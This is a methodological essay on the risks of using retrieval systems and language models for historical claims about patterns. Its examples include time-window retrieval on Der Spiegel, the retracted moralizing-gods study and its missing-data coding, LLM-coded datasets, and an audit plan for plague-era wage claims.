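Readers can use the first three items to check a claim about one case. The last two matter more for a claim about a pattern, because they show where the system looked and what it left out. But these two items can't reveal a document that the archive lost or never scanned, so the record also needs to describe the collection's gaps.

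A full record could be long, because TRACE makes about 34 calls to a model for each question. A historian is unlikely to read every rejected passage, but a sample might be enough to spot a bias, such as routinely discarding passages from one newspaper. Bian and colleagues plan a user study to test whether this kind of record makes checking quicker or gives experts better reason to trust the results.

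## Can retrieved passages support a pattern across many cases?

Suppose a model cites ten passages about wages after the plague, and a historian checks that each one supports its sentence. The historian still doesn't know why the system retrieved those ten passages rather than others. An ordinary retrieval system selects the passages most similar to the question. This is sensible for finding a single fact, but it produces a poor sample of the past because it favors periods and places whose writers used the question's words or wrote a great deal about its subject.

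### Searching with the wrong decade's words

Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann measured this bias in 102,189 articles from the West German news magazine *Der Spiegel*, published between 1950 and 1979. They wanted to know how people had written about computers, whose German names changed quickly. Writers in the 1950s called a computer an *Elektronenhirn*, or electronic brain. By the late 1960s the usual word was *Computer*, and in the 1970s the abbreviation *EDV*, for electronic data processing, was common too. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann searched with each decade's vocabulary and kept the 50 most similar passages each time:

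| Vocabulary in the search | Passages from the same decade | That decade's share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 48% | 23.6% |
| 1960s | 48% | 35.5% |
| 1970s | 72% | 41.0% |

The search with 1970s vocabulary returned no passages from the 1950s. A historian who searched for "Computer" might conclude that the magazine had hardly discussed computers before 1960.

Combining all three vocabularies gave each decade a reasonable share of the results, but the years 1950 to 1954 supplied only 4.2 percent of the passages, although they make up 10.9 percent of the collection. Keyword search was even more lopsided, with over 61 percent of its matches from the 1970s and 10.7 percent from the 1950s.

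Uneven coverage, like vocabulary, can skew search results. When a magazine debates a subject intensely for a few years, articles from those years fill the top of the list and push down equally relevant ones from quieter times. The same probably happens with places. Historians have written far more about English wages than about the dozen or so surviving observations from Egypt, so a search for wages after the Black Death could easily return many passages about England before any about Cairo.

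### Equal shares for each period

Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann's remedy is to divide the years into windows and retrieve the same number of passages from each. Six five-year windows with 20 passages each would cover the whole collection. The articles this method added came mostly from the 1950s and were less similar to the query than those they replaced, with an average similarity of 0.703 compared with 0.753.

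Retrieving the same number of passages from each period helps with comparing periods, but pooling those passages can be misleading. Suppose 500 of 1,000 articles from one period express fear of computers, and 400 of 4,000 from another. Random samples of 20 from each would contain about 10 and 2 fearful articles, which correctly suggests rates of 50 and 10 percent. Pooling the samples gives 30 percent, while the true share across both periods is 18 percent. Within each period, the software also still selects the passages most similar to the query, so they aren't a random sample.

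Similarity is also a weak guide to whether a passage helps answer a historical question. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann had Gemini 2.5 Pro read 120 passages from readers' letters and, after giving its reasons, score each from 1 to 10 for what it revealed about hopes and fears of automation. The rank correlation between these scores and vector similarity was 0.275, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One text from 1956 was near the bottom for similarity but scored 9 because it described workers' fear of losing their jobs to automatic machinery, a threat it called "rationalization".

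The correlation may understate the real relationship, since all 120 passages had already come from a search on the subject and 87.5 percent scored 8 or higher. The model's scores also can't be taken as correct answers. Four models ranked another 30 letters in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.96, but some gave much higher scores than others. Claude Haiku 4.5's and Mistral Large's scores were within one point of each other on only 27 percent of the letters. A rule such as "keep everything that scores at least 7" would therefore produce a different collection with each model.

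The design also separates searching from interpretation. The historian first describes the material to find, such as West German coverage of automation from 1950 to 1970, then accepts or rejects the results, and only then asks a model how attitudes changed. This precaution is useful for a claim like the one about plague. "How did plague raise wages?" is a bad search query because it contains the expected answer, and a search may favor passages that share its wording.

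In a trial of the second stage, models wrote summaries of 65 letters. In several summaries, readers' mood turned against automation in 1964, well before the late 1970s, the date in an established account. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann opened one of the cited letters and found that the quotation was genuine, but the letter's writer was complaining that *Der Spiegel*'s coverage created a mood of panic. The magazine had run a cover story on automation that year, which could have prompted a burst of letters without any wider change of mood. Each window in this trial also covered a decade, so letters from 1964 could take up much of the quota for the 1960s. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann treat such summaries as proposals for a historian to test, which seems right in this case.

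They did not test whether windows lead historians to better conclusions. They have not run a user study with practicing historians, done a controlled comparison of the system with each part removed, or fairly compared keyword search with vector search. The evidence comes from one German magazine and one subject, and the relevance scores cover only readers' letters. It is good evidence that ordinary ranking distorts a sample over time, but it doesn't establish how much the remedy would change a historical finding.

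### Whose documents?

A collection can cover every decade and still contain only one point of view. In *Evaluating the Impact of Source Diversity for RAG in Historical Research*, Mahadeshwar, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) gathered English, French and Dutch documents about Napoleon from several countries. Three Qwen3 models answered ten questions about him with and without these documents.

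The answers seemed to mean much the same thing by standard measures of similarity, but frame semantics, which classifies the kind of situation a sentence's words describe, showed substantial changes in perspective. In an invented example, "Napoleon liberated the city" and "Napoleon occupied the city" share almost every word but cast him in opposite roles. The models gave similar, flattened accounts in all three languages when they had no documents. Adding documents made the perspectives more varied, in different ways for each language.

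The result suggests that a pattern found in French documents might look different in Dutch ones, although more variety doesn't make an answer more accurate, and these measures don't test accuracy. Quotas by language or country could help, as time windows do with decades. For wages after the plague, that might mean retrieving the same number of passages for Egypt, Spain and England, including some from studies in Arabic and Spanish.

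### A pattern that depended on missing data

Another approach is to code every case by the same rule instead of relying on whichever passages a search returns. In *Big Gods and big science*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) argue that testing theories of history with anecdotes inevitably leads to cherry-picking, and that the only solution is to quantify history. Their team's dispute over moralizing gods is a good test of that argument because it arose from the coding.

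The dispute concerns moralizing gods, meaning gods or other supernatural forces that punish people for wronging one another. According to one theory, belief in them helped strangers cooperate and so allowed small societies to become large ones. If so, the belief should come first and growth should speed up afterward. Whitehouse, François and colleagues tested this in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (*Nature*, 2019), using Seshat databank data on 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years. They combined 51 measures into a complexity score from 0 to 1. In the 12 regions with data from before and after moralizing gods first appeared, complexity had grown more than five times as fast before as after. Belief in these gods usually appeared around the time a society reached a million people.

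Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) re-examined the data in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*. Of the 801 observations about moralizing gods, 490 were labeled "unknown" or "suspected unknown". The original team's analysis scripts changed all 490 to "absent", and their article did not mention the change. The correlation between "missing" and "absent" was 0.97, which implies that only about a dozen of the roughly 500 absences in the analysis had been recorded as absent. The remaining 300 or so observations recorded the gods as present.

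A simple calculation shows how much the unknown values matter. Let *R* be the number of recorded presences, *U* the number of unknowns and *N* the total:

lowest possible share with moralizing gods = *R* ÷ *N* = 300 ÷ 801 ≈ 37 percent

highest possible share = (*R* + *U*) ÷ *N* = 790 ÷ 801 ≈ 99 percent

Changing every unknown to "absent" gives the lowest figure in this range. It also biases the dates, because the unknowns were mostly small societies without writing, and moralizing gods generally entered the record only once someone could write about them. In Hawai'i, these gods first appear in the record when Europeans arrive, although reconstructions from later ethnography suggest that islanders already believed in such gods.

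Beheim and colleagues then moved the first appearance of the gods back by one century in every region, the smallest step the data allow. This reversed the result, so that complexity grew faster after the gods appeared. An invented region shows how one century can matter so much:

| Century | Complexity score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.62 |

If the gods first appear in century 3, complexity rose by 0.29 in the century before and by 0.02 in the century after. If they first appear in century 2, it rose by 0.01 before and 0.29 after. Several real regions had jumps like this because an empire conquered them. The recorded populations of the Deccan, Sogdiana and the Kachi Plain rose from a few thousand to between 18 and 22 million within a century because the coders gave each region the population of its conqueror.

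The reversal doesn't show that the gods came first. In an early reply, *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, one of the original authors objected that the reanalysis mishandled places where the belief had arrived by conquest or diffusion from a society that was already complex. The objection is fair when the date of a conquest is known, because moving the belief's first appearance back a century puts it in the region before the people who brought it. Beheim and colleagues also repeated the test without the six regions affected by conquest or missionaries. They then found no clear difference between growth before and after the gods appeared, even when they moved the date of appearance back a century. Moving it back three centuries produced the reversal again.

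Their own estimate of when moralizing gods emerged needs caution too. After removing the unknown values, they used a statistical model to predict them, and it estimated that the gods emerged about 960 years before the first records. But a model fitted to about 300 presences and a dozen absences will tend to predict moralizing gods almost everywhere.

### Retraction and recoding

The original team retracted the article in 2021. In the retraction notice, printed by Retraction Watch (2021), they accepted that they should have labeled parts of the data "absent" or "inferred absent" from the start, instead of converting unknown values during the analysis. They added that refined data and analyses still strongly supported their original conclusions. Beheim told Retraction Watch that he objected less to the conclusion than to the lack of transparency about missing data. His group had posted its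 critique in May 2019, and *Nature* accepted it about 21 months later.

The team then expanded and recoded the data. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (2022) again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralizing gods. A companion study by Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues attributed the rise of both mainly to warfare supported by available resources.

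Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023), in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, argued that the companion study could not test its hypothesis because of problems at every step, from producing the data to reporting the results. Turchin and colleagues replied that these critics had overlooked 210 pages of narratives and 219 pages of tables that justify the codes. The retraction therefore doesn't mean that the original conclusion was false, and the later studies haven't ended the argument.

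### What citations alone would not have revealed

Checking the original article's references would not have exposed the problem. A reference can support a record that moralizing gods were present, but there was nothing to look up for an absence that a script had created. Critics needed other records:

| Open record | What it revealed |
|---|---|
| Coded values | 61 percent of the observations about moralizing gods were unknown |
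| Analysis scripts | The unknown values became absences |
| Population figures by century | Conquest produced sudden jumps in complexity |
| Dates of first appearance | Moving them by one century reversed the result |

The new tables can be criticized in more detail because they give a reason for each code. Seshat Databank's *Moralizing Supernatural Concern and Punishment* uses the code "inferred absent" for morality as the primary concern of religion in Latium, the region around Rome, from 3600 to 510 BCE. The reasons include evidence from the Twelve Tables and other sources from the early Roman Republic, which began around 509 BCE, so the coders have projected this evidence back more than three thousand years.

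The code for the Paris Basin, which Turchin and colleagues quote in their reply, has a smaller gap. It covers 3200 to 27 BCE, but the stated reason extends the inference back only to the Bell Beaker period, which archaeologists usually date from about 2800 BCE at the earliest. That leaves the first four centuries without a stated reason. Both codes could still be right, but a skeptic can change the early centuries to "unknown" and rerun the analysis. The tables already use "unknown" for the Mande people of the Inland Niger Delta, where there is too little evidence to judge either way.

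### When a model codes the cases

Seshat took many people years to compile. A language model can fill in a similar table within hours, but its training data may already have included the pattern the table is supposed to show.

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) quantifies a theory from *The Narrow Corridor*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty depends on a balance between the power of the state and the power of society. Four models scored both kinds of power from 0 to 10 for 12 countries, decade by decade. For each decade, a model listed the main events, then used that list and the earlier scores to choose the new scores. The project cost about $15. The models had no documents to consult, so all the scores came from recall.

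Most countries' scores matched the book's theory, with Zambia as the main exception. This is very weak support for the theory, because the prompts named the book and its authors. In the published example, on Britain from 1829 to 1838, the model ended its list of events with a note that Acemoglu and Robinson treat this period as balanced growth within the corridor. The software copied that note into the scoring prompt, and the model then justified its scores with the phrase "balanced growth within the corridor".

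Songhori also compared the scores with V-Dem, a database in which experts rate countries' political institutions. The society scores often rose and fell with V-Dem's, but changes in the state scores showed little relation to V-Dem's for most countries, partly because V-Dem's state measure covers only control of territory. Songhori acknowledges that the models had almost certainly seen V-Dem in training, so agreement with it can't establish accuracy. Agreement among the four models can't establish it either, since they may have learned the same mistake from the same texts.

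The article makes at least one chronological error. It describes state power in the Congo as peaking under Mobutu and then collapsing around independence in 1960, but Mobutu took power in 1965. Songhori has released the models' lists of events, so a reader could check whether the mistake affected the scores, but the lists don't include sources. Because each score builds on earlier ones, an early error can affect every later decade. A stronger test would have models score unfamiliar countries from documents, using prompts that don't mention the theory.

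Fukui (2026) took more precautions in *A molecular clock for writing systems*, investigating whether scripts change at a steady rate, as DNA roughly does, and whether political force disrupts that rate. Claude helped code 50 yes-or-no features for 300 writing and notation systems, under human supervision. Fukui then used the differences between scripts to estimate when each split from its parent. The estimates followed the archaeological dates closely (*R*² = 0.919, where 1 is a perfect fit) but were off by 979 years on average.

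Claude had learned many of those dates in training and might have coded the features to fit them. To check for this, Fukui had two people code 40 of the scripts without information on dates or politics. Their agreement was 0.877 with each other and 0.929 with Claude, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that Claude coded much as a careful person would, but weaker evidence against circular reasoning, because people who recognize a script such as Egyptian hieroglyphs also know roughly how old it is.

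Some features also overlap with what the study tries to explain. One records whether a colonizer imposed the script, and the study tests whether political intervention makes scripts depart from the steady rate. When Fukui removed nine such features, the correlation between intervention and departure from that rate fell only from 0.556 to 0.505, but the average dating error grew from 979 to 1,539 years. The remaining features still include writing on clay and writing in digital form, which are clues to a script's age.

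Like the moralizing-gods team, Fukui coded missing values as absent, but these made up only 2.7 percent of the table, and Fukui reported this in the article.

### How errors add up

Even if a fair procedure selects the cases, some of the claims about them will lack support. In the more favorable audit of Google's AI Overviews, cited pages supported 89 percent of claims. If ten case claims each have that chance of support, independently of one another, the chance that all ten have it is:

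0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.31

About two in three reports would contain at least one unsupported case, though about 91 percent would have at least eight supported cases.

Errors are often not independent, however, because one misread table or one much-copied article can supply several regions. Suppose half of all reports come from a reliable process in which 99 percent of claims have support, and half from a poor one in which 79 percent do. The average is still 89 percent, but the chance that all ten claims have support rises:

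(0.99¹⁰ + 0.79¹⁰) ÷ 2 ≈ (0.90 + 0.09) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.50

More reports are now free of unsupported claims, but those that contain any now contain more of them. A historian who finds one unsupported case should therefore suspect the others in the same report, especially those from the same source.

A claim about a pattern can hold despite a few errors if its wording allows for exceptions. An unsupported finding may still be true, and even a false one may not change the conclusion. Suppose a report finds that wages rose in eight of ten regions and concludes that they rose in most. At least three of those eight findings would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail. If each has an independent 11 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of that is about 5 percent. The claim that wages rose everywhere is much easier to refute, because one region where they fell is enough.

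Errors in one direction, such as the drift in the models' temperature ratings, are more dangerous. If wages rose in five regions and fell in five, and a model misreads two of the falls as rises, it will report a pattern that doesn't exist, with wages rising in seven regions and falling in three.

### An audit of the claim about plague and wages

An audit of "real wages rose after the Black Death" should settle the rules before anyone sees the results:

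1. **List the cases.** Start from a list of regions the plague reached, not from studies of wages, and keep places without wage evidence, such as Iraq.
2. **Set the inclusion rule.** For example, count a region only if it has wages and prices for unskilled workers from both before 1348 and the chosen end year. Leave the others on the list as "unknown".
3. **Code the direction.** Compare the same basket of goods in both years, and call a change of more than 5 percent a rise or a fall. Give the coder the figures without the region's name or the claim under test. Have a second person code a sample, and keep the quotation behind each figure.
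4. **Look for counterexamples.** Search each region separately for evidence of rising and of falling wages, in the local languages as well as English. Save the rejected passages with the reasons for rejecting them.
5. **Test the sensitivity.** Change the end year, the measure of wages and the treatment of unknown regions one at a time, and report any change that alters the conclusion.

The fifth step is the most revealing for this claim. The table gives provisional codes for five regions, using the findings of Jedwab, Pamuk and Shatzmiller, and their colleagues. "To check" means that the auditor needs another source or a more exact figure:

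| Region | 1350 | Late fourteenth century | 1430 to 1450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Fell | To check | Rose |
| Florence | Rose | To check | To check |
| Egypt | Unknown | Rose | Fell |
| Spain | To check | Fell | To check |
| Iraq | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Every column has one rise, one fall and three gaps. By the calculation used for the moralizing gods, wages could have risen in one to four of the five regions, or 20 to 80 percent, whichever end date the auditor chooses. More research could fill most of the gaps. Until then, a model could report that real wages had risen in England by about 1450 and had fallen in Egypt by 1430, but the table doesn't support a general claim about the regions the plague reached.
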